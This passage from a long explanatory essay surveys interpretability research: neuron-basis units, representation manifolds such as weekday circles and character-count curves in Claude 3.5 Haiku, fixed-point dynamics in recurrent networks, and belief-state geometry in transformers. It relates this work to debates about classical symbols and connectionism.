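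Other recent work also supports using neurons as units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which predates Cammarata's essay, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

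The evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier older than InceptionV1, is less favourable. According to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, principal components explain AlexNet more completely and more understandably than neurons do. Cammarata could blame AlexNet's older design, but the result still counts against a claim about neural networks in general.

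Even if single neurons were readable, the connections between them would still be hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still regard neurons as polysemantic, but argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfect features would interfere with one another in the residual stream. The weights can then seem to connect units that are never active together, so a circuit diagram based on the weights would include many connections that do nothing useful.

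### Doubts about the larger claim

Several researchers thought the essay promised too much. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their objections from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the basic problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no reason to change the overall picture of interpretability much.

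The companion paper, which came after these comments, partly answers Potts, at least for one model. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two numbers measure different things. Someone could know what every word in a legal code means without knowing how a court would decide a case. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

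### Labels without grammar

If nearly every neuron had one meaning, atomism would have strong support, because the network's parts would carry their own content. Classicism would gain much less. Fodor and Pylyshyn's connectionist machine has perfectly readable nodes, but it isn't classical, because the node for "A" is not part of the node for "A&B". A language model with a clear label for every neuron could be a much larger machine of the same kind.

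An example from Shone and Dunlap shows that a neuron can be readable without being a symbol. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single neuron promotes the word "John" both in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated meanings if we look only at the texts that activate it, but it has the same effect on the output in both. Even so, it doesn't stand for a particular John, as the classical symbol JOHN would have to. Its activation is also a single number for each token, with no separate part to mark whether John loves someone or is loved.

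A survey of neurons could easily miss whatever syntax a transformer has, since attention, not the MLP, moves information between words. Researchers have found binding IDs and tensor products in the vectors of the residual stream. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the subject of a sentence is a person. Its label would be clear, but the network might have a separate primitive feature for each person as subject, or unbind the subject role and respond to whatever fills it. To find out which, researchers would have to study how the neuron reads the residual stream, where Linsefors still expects superposition.

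## What if concepts lie on curved surfaces instead of single directions?

A neuron's activation and a latent's entry in a sparse code are single numbers, so each can record only how strongly something is present. Many of the variables a language model tracks have more structure than that. The day of the week, for example, has seven possible values that follow one another in a cycle. Some researchers therefore study the activation vectors for all of a variable's values together. These vectors form a shape, and each vector's meaning depends on its position on the shape and which other vectors are near it. If the shape is a curve or a curved surface, researchers call it a manifold. Churchland proposed in 1989 that position and distance give concepts their meaning. The newer experiments also test whether a network uses the shape.

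### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle, each about 51 degrees from the next. Sunday is then next to Monday, whereas on a straight line from Monday to Sunday they would be at opposite ends. Moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a language model from the French company Mistral. They needed a definition that would distinguish a feature with two dimensions from two ordinary features side by side. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into parts $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ that are either never active together or statistically independent:

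$$p(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$$

A position on a map might reduce to latitude and longitude, if the two are independent. A feature for dog breeds might reduce to one direction for each breed, because each dog has only one breed. The weekday circle is irreducible. However we rotate the axes, one coordinate still gives information about the other. For example, a point at the far right of the circle must have a height of zero. Real activations fit this definition only approximately, so the researchers scored how closely each candidate fit it.

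To find candidates, the researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret, and they did not know why there were so few.

They then asked models to complete texts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 got only 8 of 49 right despite having the circle, so a network can have such a shape without being able to use it for this task. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. In these two models, the researchers replaced the point for the day in the text with the ideal point for another day, such as Thursday. They set the part of the activation outside the circle's plane to its average over all the texts. If the circle encodes the day, the models should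 now complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday". In early layers, this edit changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the point's angle determined the answer.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by turning the circle of months. The circle is present at the position of the word "August", but it is missing at the end of the question in the layer where the model combines August with "six months after". There the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. When they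 copied in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, it tended to answer "February".

The two experiments are compatible because the one by Engels and colleagues shows that the circle encodes which day or month the text mentions, but not how the model does arithmetic with it. A shape can therefore look like the natural way to solve a task even if the network solves it differently.

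### Counting characters along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced a case in which the network does compute with the shape. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the length of each line. In their main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

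The model first counts the characters since the last line break. Several attention heads each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and correct it if the tokens are unusually long or short. Each head in the first layer moves the vector roughly along a straight line, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve.

To see this curve, the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages, which formed a twisting curve somewhat like a helix. A linear probe could still predict the count very well (R² = 0.985). Someone who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

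A curve that winds through six dimensions can represent 150 counts with vectors of similar length and still separate neighbouring counts fairly well. Along a single direction, either the vectors for high counts would have to be enormous, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. Giving each count its own dimension would waste space by using 150 dimensions.

The researchers then intervened on these six dimensions. Removing them greatly harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

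Next, the model compares the count with the width of earlier lines. It represents this width on another curve, at the positions of the line breaks. An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix and the vectors at earlier positions by another. It then takes the dot product of the first result with each of the others, and reads most from the positions where the dot product is highest. Some heads' matrices rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

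A made-up two-dimensional example shows how this detects the end of a line. Let each character be worth 2 degrees on a circle, so a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. Let the head turn the count forward by 10 degrees. A count of 45 then moves from 90 to 100 degrees and matches the width, giving a dot product of 1. A count of 10 moves to 30 degrees and gives only 0.34. The same turn matches a count of 75 with a width of 80, so the head doesn't need a separate rule for each width. This wouldn't work if both numbers lay on a straight line, because their product would keep growing as the count grew.

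One such head is not enough, because in Haiku the output of one head was similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes these cases.

Finally, the model compares the space remaining with the length of the next word. It represents the two lengths in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues admit that this explanation is incomplete for words made of several tokens.

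The researchers also used their account to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" in the aluminium text without changing the length of the lines, these heads read from it as well as from the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

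In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving the shape of a model's internal representations would improve its behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its representations closer to an ideal shape, without training it on the right answers. In the task about months, the ideal shapes were the circles on which the model represents numbers. (On a circle with a period of 10, for example, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point.) Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training. In the line-break task, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but ordinary training reduced it further, to 4.6.

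But copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy on months only to 37.3%. The shape is clearly connected to the computation, but repairing it isn't enough, so the training must have changed something else the computation depends on.

### One process, two descriptions

Before turning to curves, Gurnee and colleagues trained a dictionary of 10 million latents, using a relative of the SAE, and drew a circuit of the latents that affected the line break. Ten latents tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. The table gives both descriptions of the process.

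| Step | In terms of latents | In terms of curves |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters | Two or three of ten latents are active, each covering a range of counts | The vector moves along a curve in six dimensions |
| Detect the end of the line | Latents for the count and for the line width excite latents for the space remaining | Attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other |
| Choose a word or a new line | Latents for the space remaining and for "aluminum" excite a latent that promotes a new line | A flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't |

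Both descriptions are accurate, apart from small reconstruction errors. The ten latents can reproduce the curve for all 150 counts because neighbouring latents blend into one another. But the description using latents is much longer because it needs a separate connection for each pair of ranges, while one rotation covers them all. The researchers call this extra length a complexity tax.

The latents were still useful because they gave the researchers a clue about which variable a curve represented, and a curve is easy to study once you know the variable. When the researchers began with probes alone, they made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

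The comparison is awkward for atomism. The latent for 35 to 55 characters has a clear label, but nothing special happens at 35 or 55, and another dictionary might divide the curve elsewhere. If the curve has a natural unit of meaning, it is the whole variable, character count.

### Why the vectors form curves

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, separate two things that a single direction runs together, namely whether a feature is present and what value it has. They write an activation vector as

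$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\,\mathbf{v}_f(x)$$

For an input $x$, the number $\rho_f(x)$ measures how strongly feature $f$ is present, and the unit vector $\mathbf{v}_f(x)$ depends on the feature's value. If $f$ is colour, $\rho_f$ indicates whether the text mentions a colour and $\mathbf{v}_f$ indicates which one. The ordinary linear picture is the special case in which $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the same for every input.

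They then assume that values and vectors match one to one and that small changes in value produce small changes in the vector. The vectors then form a shape of the same basic kind as the values, so years form a curve with two ends and colours form a loop. If the cosine similarity of nearby vectors also depends only on how far apart their values are, distances along the manifold are proportional to distances between values. Straight-line distances may not be proportional, because a curve can bend back towards itself. In GPT-2, the order of twentieth-century years along their curve matched their true order almost perfectly (rank correlation above 0.99).

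Modell and colleagues suggest that curves bend through more dimensions than necessary because this lets later layers read more from the vector with a single dot product. Suppose a network stores the values 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Any weight on that number gives a reading that only rises or only falls. If the network also stores the square of each value, the points are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on a curve. The weights (4, −1) then give readings of 3, 4 and 3, so a neuron can detect the middle value.

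The statistics of text can also produce a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words in passages of text and then reconstruct them. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the network arranged the months in a circle. Interference between overlapping features often helped the network reconstruct words, whereas in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues it was mostly noise. For example, "December" made "Christmas" easier to reconstruct. When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions moved closer to right angles with each other and the circle disappeared.

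In that network, each month was a separate feature that could be present or absent, and a passage could contain several. Prieto and colleagues contrast these features with ones that encode a value. They trained another network to give the direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network couldn't learn from how often cities occurred together. It learned something like a map, and linear probes could read a city's coordinates from its vector. Keeping only the coordinates gave 93% accuracy, while removing them gave 22%.

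A circle of months in a plot could therefore be either one variable with twelve values, or twelve features that overlap because of how people write. Only the first challenges the idea that each feature has its own direction. Engels and colleagues' intervention suggests that Mistral represents the days of the week as values of one variable, but researchers have not run such a test on most published circles.

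### What happens to sparse autoencoders

A circle lies in a plane, so an SAE could describe the whole circle with four latents that point right, left, up and down. But as with the coloured shapes, the sparsity term favours using one latent that points straight at a vector rather than two that add up to it. The SAE therefore tends to learn a separate latent for each part of the circle, which is one way features split.

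In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, and shatters the manifold if separate latents cover separate parts. Dilution is in between, with many latents overlapping and no small group being enough. SAEs trained on synthetic manifolds showed all three outcomes, depending on how many latents could be active at once. The researchers also tried five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. Among the latents that responded to calendar years, some tracked the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, and others helped to indicate the decade.

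This may explain some SAE failures. There are many equally good ways to divide a curve into overlapping pieces, so SAEs with different random seeds can learn different latents from the same representation. Steering with one latent can also push a vector off the curve, where later layers may not process it properly. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of latents whose activity is related. One such group formed a manifold they had not been looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. They consider searching for groups a workaround until someone designs a method for finding shapes directly.

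A sparse code can also be poor at approximating a curved surface. When only a few latents are active, their possible sums form a flat region, and the surface bends away from it. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) examined 844 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They measured the curvature of each layer's activations and their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which nearby vectors vary. A sphere's surface, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though the sphere sits in three-dimensional space. These measurements were better than a layer's depth in the network at predicting how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew.

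Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models, so the researchers also built 150 artificial manifolds in which they varied the two separately. Raising the dimension mainly made reconstruction improve more slowly as latents were added, while raising the curvature mainly increased the error that remained with the largest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. This is good evidence that curvature contributes to dark matter, but it doesn't show that the error would remain with an unlimited dictionary. It also concerns the overall shape of a layer's activations, which need not consist of simple curves representing concepts such as days and years.

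Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a group of ReLU latents, however large, can't isolate certain concepts. The latents would have to be active together on every example of the concept and on nothing else, which is impossible if other inputs lie between the examples. If the examples form a ring, for instance, latents that are all active on the whole ring are also all active on any input in the middle.

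### Storing order by size

All the curves so far lie in flat regions with only a few dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore regard their circles as linear in a broader sense and propose that activation vectors are sums of features that may each have several dimensions. The circles refute a linear representation hypothesis that requires one direction per feature, but not this broader version.

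Small recurrent networks are a counterexample to both. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks used a different scale, rather than a different direction, to store the token at each position. Larger networks learned linear representations.

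Suppose token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1), and the network stores the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of that size.

| Sequence | Vector |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

The larger number shows which token came first, but no single direction shows which came second, because the vectors move steadily along a straight line from the top of the table to the bottom while the second token alternates between A and B. To read the second token, the network has to identify the first, subtract its contribution and use what remains.

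Every sequence has its own vector and any token can go in any position, so this code can represent all the rearrangements that systematicity requires. But the tokens share all their dimensions, so the code fails even the amended tokening condition, which requires each part to have dimensions that no other part uses.

### A variable without a discrete symbol

The shapes of classical symbols are arbitrary. The numeral 7 looks no more like 8 than like 3, and a programmer could swap two numerals throughout a machine and its rules without changing what it computes. On the character curve, by contrast, the vectors for 41 and 42 are similar because the counts are similar, and the attention heads depend on that similarity. The heads respond to how far along the curve a vector lies, whereas a classical process responds to how a representation's parts are arranged. Operations along a curve therefore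 lack the second mark of a classical system. The vector's six coordinates don't count as parts in this sense, because they are no more symbols than a ship's distances north and east of a harbour are.

The other two marks may still hold. If a few dimensions are reserved for a curve, its current value is a real part of the activation vector by the amended rule, even though no single direction represents 42. Its content also seems fairly stable. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted a vector averaged over many texts, the model used it as the corresponding count. Their probes were typically off by about five characters, so the content is approximate, but Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't require it to be exact. The "@@" trick makes the model miscount, which is different from changing what its vectors mean.

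A curve can also fill a role. In the line-break task, 45 characters can be the length of the current line so far or the full width of an earlier one. The vectors for these are only weakly similar, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but a single attention head's matrices line up the two curves across the whole plotted range, from 40 to 150 characters. Unrelated features, such as the primitive features *John-as-subject* and *John-as-object*, would need a separate link for every pair. We would expect this alignment from matrix binding, with a quantity in place of a name. It also fits Piccinini's suggestion that graded representations could fill roles without being digital symbols.

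This case is modest, however, because the model only compares two numbers, and two smooth curves are easier to line up than two lists of names. A harder test would use a sentence such as "Ann arrives on Monday and Bob arrives on Thursday". Researchers could check whether both days lie on the same circle, and whether moving Ann's day around the circle leaves Bob's unchanged.

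## Can a network be understood as a dynamical system?

As Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a line of text, its activation vectors move along the curve that represents the character count. The curve's shape shows which counts the model can tell apart, but it doesn't explain the movement. To explain that, we can treat a network as a dynamical system, whose current state and any input determine how the state changes next. Elman described grammar as a path through a network's states as early as 1991. Some philosophers went further and argued that such descriptions could replace symbols altogether.

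### A memory made of two numbers

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, illustrate the basic ideas with two numbers that change at these rates:

$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2 \qquad\qquad \dot{x}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - x_2$$

A dot over a variable stands for its rate of change. The current pair of values is the system's state, the plane of all possible pairs is its state space, and the path of the state through the plane is a trajectory.

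Suppose the state starts at (0.5, 0). The first rate is 0 and the second is 0.25, so the state moves straight up. Once $x_2$ is above zero, $x_1$ starts to grow, and the trajectory bends to the right. It approaches (1, 0.5), where both rates are zero. Such a point is called a fixed point, and this one is an attractor because nearby states move towards it. Another attractor is at (−1, −0.5). The origin is also a fixed point, but it is a saddle, so states move towards it along one line and away from it along another. A state that passes close to it ends up at one attractor or the other.

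This system can store one bit. The state stays at one attractor until an input pushes it across the boundary that runs through the saddle, and then it moves to the other attractor. A system with a line or ring of fixed points can store a continuous quantity, such as a direction, because the state stays wherever the input left it.

### The steam engine and the mind

Tim van Gelder, who had earlier defended functional composition, proposed in 1995 that minds might work like the Watt governor, a device James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a new valve setting and sending a command. The governor has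 no such steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, and a few equations describe both. In Tonneau's summary, van Gelder suggested that cognition is more like a dynamical system without representations than like a digital computer.

Van Gelder stated the dynamical hypothesis more fully in 1998. Roughly, the hypothesis is that changes in some system of quantities within a person or animal produce each kind of cognitive performance, and that we should explain the performance through those changes. The distances between the system's states must matter, as they do on the character curve but not between the symbols of a digital computer.

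One of van Gelder's examples comes from the psychologist Scott Kelso. People who wag both index fingers slowly can keep them either in step or exactly out of step. As they speed up, the second pattern becomes unstable and they switch to the first. Kelso's model explains this with one variable, the timing of one finger relative to the other. At low speeds it has two attractors, and at high speeds only one.

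One objection is that everything is a dynamical system, including the circuits of a laptop. Van Gelder replied that the dynamical hypothesis concerns the highest level at which we can explain a system's performance, and at that level a laptop adding up someone's taxes is manipulating symbols. His reply also limits what we can conclude from the fact that a neural network obeys equations, since a network that implemented a classical machine would obey them too. We have to ask whether a description in terms of quantities is still the best one when we explain how the network performs its task, rather than how single units behave.

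The main reply to van Gelder is that a dynamical system can contain representations. William Bechtel argued in 1998 that the governor has one, because the angle of its arms carries information about the engine's speed, which the valve uses to control that speed. Van Gelder had objected that the angle lags behind the speed whenever the speed is changing. But a thermometer also takes a minute to respond, and it still indicates the temperature. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a researcher who had long liked van Gelder's argument admits that Bechtel's may be better.

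Van Gelder regarded dynamicists who reject all representation as a small but influential group. Most dynamicists look for representations among attractors and trajectories. The dynamical hypothesis is therefore best understood as an alternative to symbols rather than to representation in general, so an interpretability researcher could accept it and still ask what each region of a network's state space represents.

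### Where a trained network comes to rest

Sussillo and Barak wanted to explain recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves and so have a state that changes over time. Running such a network will often find its attractors, but not its saddles, because the state moves away from them. They therefore defined a measure of the state's speed,

$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(\mathbf{x}) \rVert^2$$

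where $F(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of rates of change at state $\mathbf{x}$. This is zero only at fixed points. Starting from states that the network visits during its task, a program adjusts the state, not the weights, until $q$ is as small as possible.

Near a fixed point, the effect of a small displacement is almost proportional to its size, so linear equations can replace the network's complicated ones. Researchers call this linearisation. In the two-variable example, linearisation shows that a small displacement from the origin grows along the direction (1, 0.37) and shrinks along (1, −1.37).

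Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally delivered a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. The program found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three signs, and most of the others were saddles. To test whether the network used a saddle to change its memory, they gradually strengthened one pulse. The network's trajectory passed closer and closer to the saddle, then went to a new attractor.

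This is a good mechanistic explanation, but it doesn't support a dynamical view over a symbolic one. The eight attractors work like the eight settings of three switches, which are digital in the same way as a computer's states. Dynamics explains how the network holds and changes those settings.

### Adding up praise and blame

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to networks that judged whether a review was positive or negative. In the main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three dimensions captured about 90% of the variation in the network's states. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay roughly along a line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the line, words such as "horrible" pushed it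 towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The network classified each review according to the state's final position.

The line has to preserve its running total until the review ends. Linearisation gives a number $\lambda$ for each independent pattern of activity, the factor by which a displacement is multiplied at each token. Yelp reviews average about 175 words. If $\lambda$ is 0.999, 84% of a displacement remains after 175 tokens. If it is 0.99, only 17% remains. The network's slowest pattern lasted about 1,000 tokens, the next two about 100, and most others faded much sooner. The network could therefore retain the effect of an early compliment along the line, but along few other directions.

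The same mechanism appeared in four kinds of recurrent network and three collections of reviews. But it amounts to counting positive and negative words while ignoring their order, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not explain how a network might handle "not bad". The task also requires little syntax. On Yelp reviews, a model that saw only which words occurred was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the main network. On film reviews from IMDB, it beat all four kinds of recurrent network. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that dynamics can replace syntax.

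*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a network trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of the next word and "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four. The trained network had a line attractor, along with other patterns of activity that faded at rates suited to each modifier. While such a pattern lasts, it can change how far the next words push the network's state. A classical process would instead apply "not" to the phrase it belongs to, whatever the phrase's length. The four-word limit was part of the task, so the network might learn something better from real text, but this experiment shows only negation that wears off after a set number of words.

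### Reusing patterns of movement

The dynamical systems approach would offer little in place of reusable symbols if networks had to learn new dynamics for every task. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks that shared subtasks. In one task, the network had to remember a direction after the input disappeared and then respond in that direction. In the "anti" version, it had to respond in the opposite direction.

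The networks stored the remembered direction on a ring of fixed points. During the memory period, the ring lay in dimensions that did not affect the output. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated so that it did affect the output. The networks used the same ring for several tasks. The researchers call a reusable arrangement like this a dynamical motif. Other motifs divided directions into categories or reversed them.

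To check whether two tasks shared a motif, the researchers gradually blended the input that signalled one task into the input that signalled the other and tracked the fixed points. If the points moved smoothly from one task's arrangement to the other's, the researchers counted the motif as shared. A sudden jump suggested separate motifs, though blending the inputs differently might have avoided it. According to the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, these tasks suit fixed-point analysis because the inputs stay constant within each period. A network processing text, by contrast, receives a new input at every step.

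Driscoll and colleagues also silenced groups of units. Silencing a group that mattered for delayed responses hurt performance on tasks with a delayed response but not on others. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so sharing them wasn't a way of saving space.

The researchers also tested whether a network could combine old motifs in a new task. They first trained networks on an "anti" task, which required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus but had no memory period, and on a memory task with no reversal. They then froze all existing weights and trained only the input that signalled a new task, which was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. The networks learned the new task quickly, and about as well as networks that had been trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction were much slower and less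 reliable.

Driscoll and colleagues call motifs a fundamental unit of compositional computation, which is fair if composition means reusing procedures, as programmers reuse a subroutine. Each motif does the same job in several tasks, much as classicists require a symbol to keep the same content across contexts. But motifs are parts of a process, and that process need not contain a complex representation built from parts. The experimenters also largely determined the order in which a network used its motifs, by changing its inputs at each stage. The tasks could not show whether a network can apply a motif to its own result as many times as necessary, as a classical rule can. The evidence supports a kind of non-symbolic composition with very limited rules for combining motifs.

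### Cells or populations?

Neuroscientists disagree in a similar way about what should count as an explanation. David Barack and John Krakauer distinguish two views. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, we explain cognition by tracing signals through particular neurons and their connections. On the Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, we explain it by the state space of a whole population of neurons and by movement within or between such spaces. The wiring explains why the space is as it is, but is secondary in explaining thought. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023) attributes the rise of the Hopfieldian view partly to the fact that single-cell activity fails to explain many cognitive phenomena.

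Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view. Studying manifolds is closer to that view, while tracing circuits between individual neurons is Sherringtonian. A circuit diagram of feature directions combines the two, because each feature belongs to a population of neurons but the diagram still consists of nodes and links.

Driscoll and colleagues' networks give some support to the Hopfieldian side. Separate groups of units carried out separate motifs when activity could only be positive, but similar motifs were spread across the units when activity could also be negative. A list of what each unit does would differ greatly between the two cases, even though the networks solved the tasks in similar ways. But the silencing experiments show why the wiring still matters to anyone who wants to change a network's behaviour.

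One of Barack and Krakauer's arguments resembles a classicist one. Suppose one neuron represents snow, another whiteness and a third the relation expressed by "is". If only individual neurons have meanings, nothing represents the fact that snow is white. Moving to a population's state space does not solve this problem by itself, since a point that stood for the whole fact might have no systematic relation to the points for its parts. Tensor products supply such a relation by giving the space a particular structure. Barack and Krakauer accept that neuroscience still needs a theory of which operations a trajectory performs on representations.

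As with Hinton's English and Italian families, the geometry of a network's trajectories doesn't determine what they represent. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) explains that networks sorting texts into two classes often use a line of fixed points, and that networks with three classes use a triangle. To explain why a two-class network classified a review as negative, we also need to know that one end of the line stands for a negative verdict and that "horrible" moves the state towards it.

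### Belief states in transformers

Fixed-point analysis doesn't apply directly to transformers. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same weights to its state, so we can ask where the state would settle. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so there is no single step to repeat. Researchers can still study how a transformer's vectors change as evidence accumulates along a text.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, began with a theory of which states an ideal predictor would need. They assumed that a hidden process generates the text by moving between hidden states and producing a token at each move. An observer can't see the hidden state, but can assign a probability to each possibility. This list of probabilities is a belief state. If the current belief is $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ and the next token is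 $x$, the new belief is

$$\boldsymbol{\eta}' = \frac{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}}{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of producing $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle should update as follows.

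| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After "0, 1", the observer knows the exact position in the cycle, but after "1, 0", two positions remain possible. The next digit is equally uncertain in both cases, but the beliefs differ and lead to different predictions about later digits. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

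Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such a process would contain a copy of this plot, possibly stretched or tilted, in its residual stream. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, the predicted plot is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to look for the predicted beliefs in its 64-dimensional vectors. The fractal appeared on a two-dimensional plane and became clearer during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

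Mess3 is not the best test of the theory. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that its belief states are linearly equivalent to the next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal.

Shai and colleagues' other process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that shows whether they differ, and many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). But the researchers found this geometry only when they joined the vectors from all layers, and they did not test whether the network had a mechanism for updating its beliefs. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski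 and colleagues argued that it has a restricted one, because attention combines evidence from earlier positions in parallel instead of revising one belief token by token.

Balcells and colleagues extended the work to six ordinary language models with billions of parameters. They gave the models long sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden processes, chosen because the models could learn to predict them well from the sequence alone. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then obtained causal evidence, which the original study lacked, by editing the part of the activation that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the edit was consistent with the right belief and became much worse when it inserted an unrelated one.

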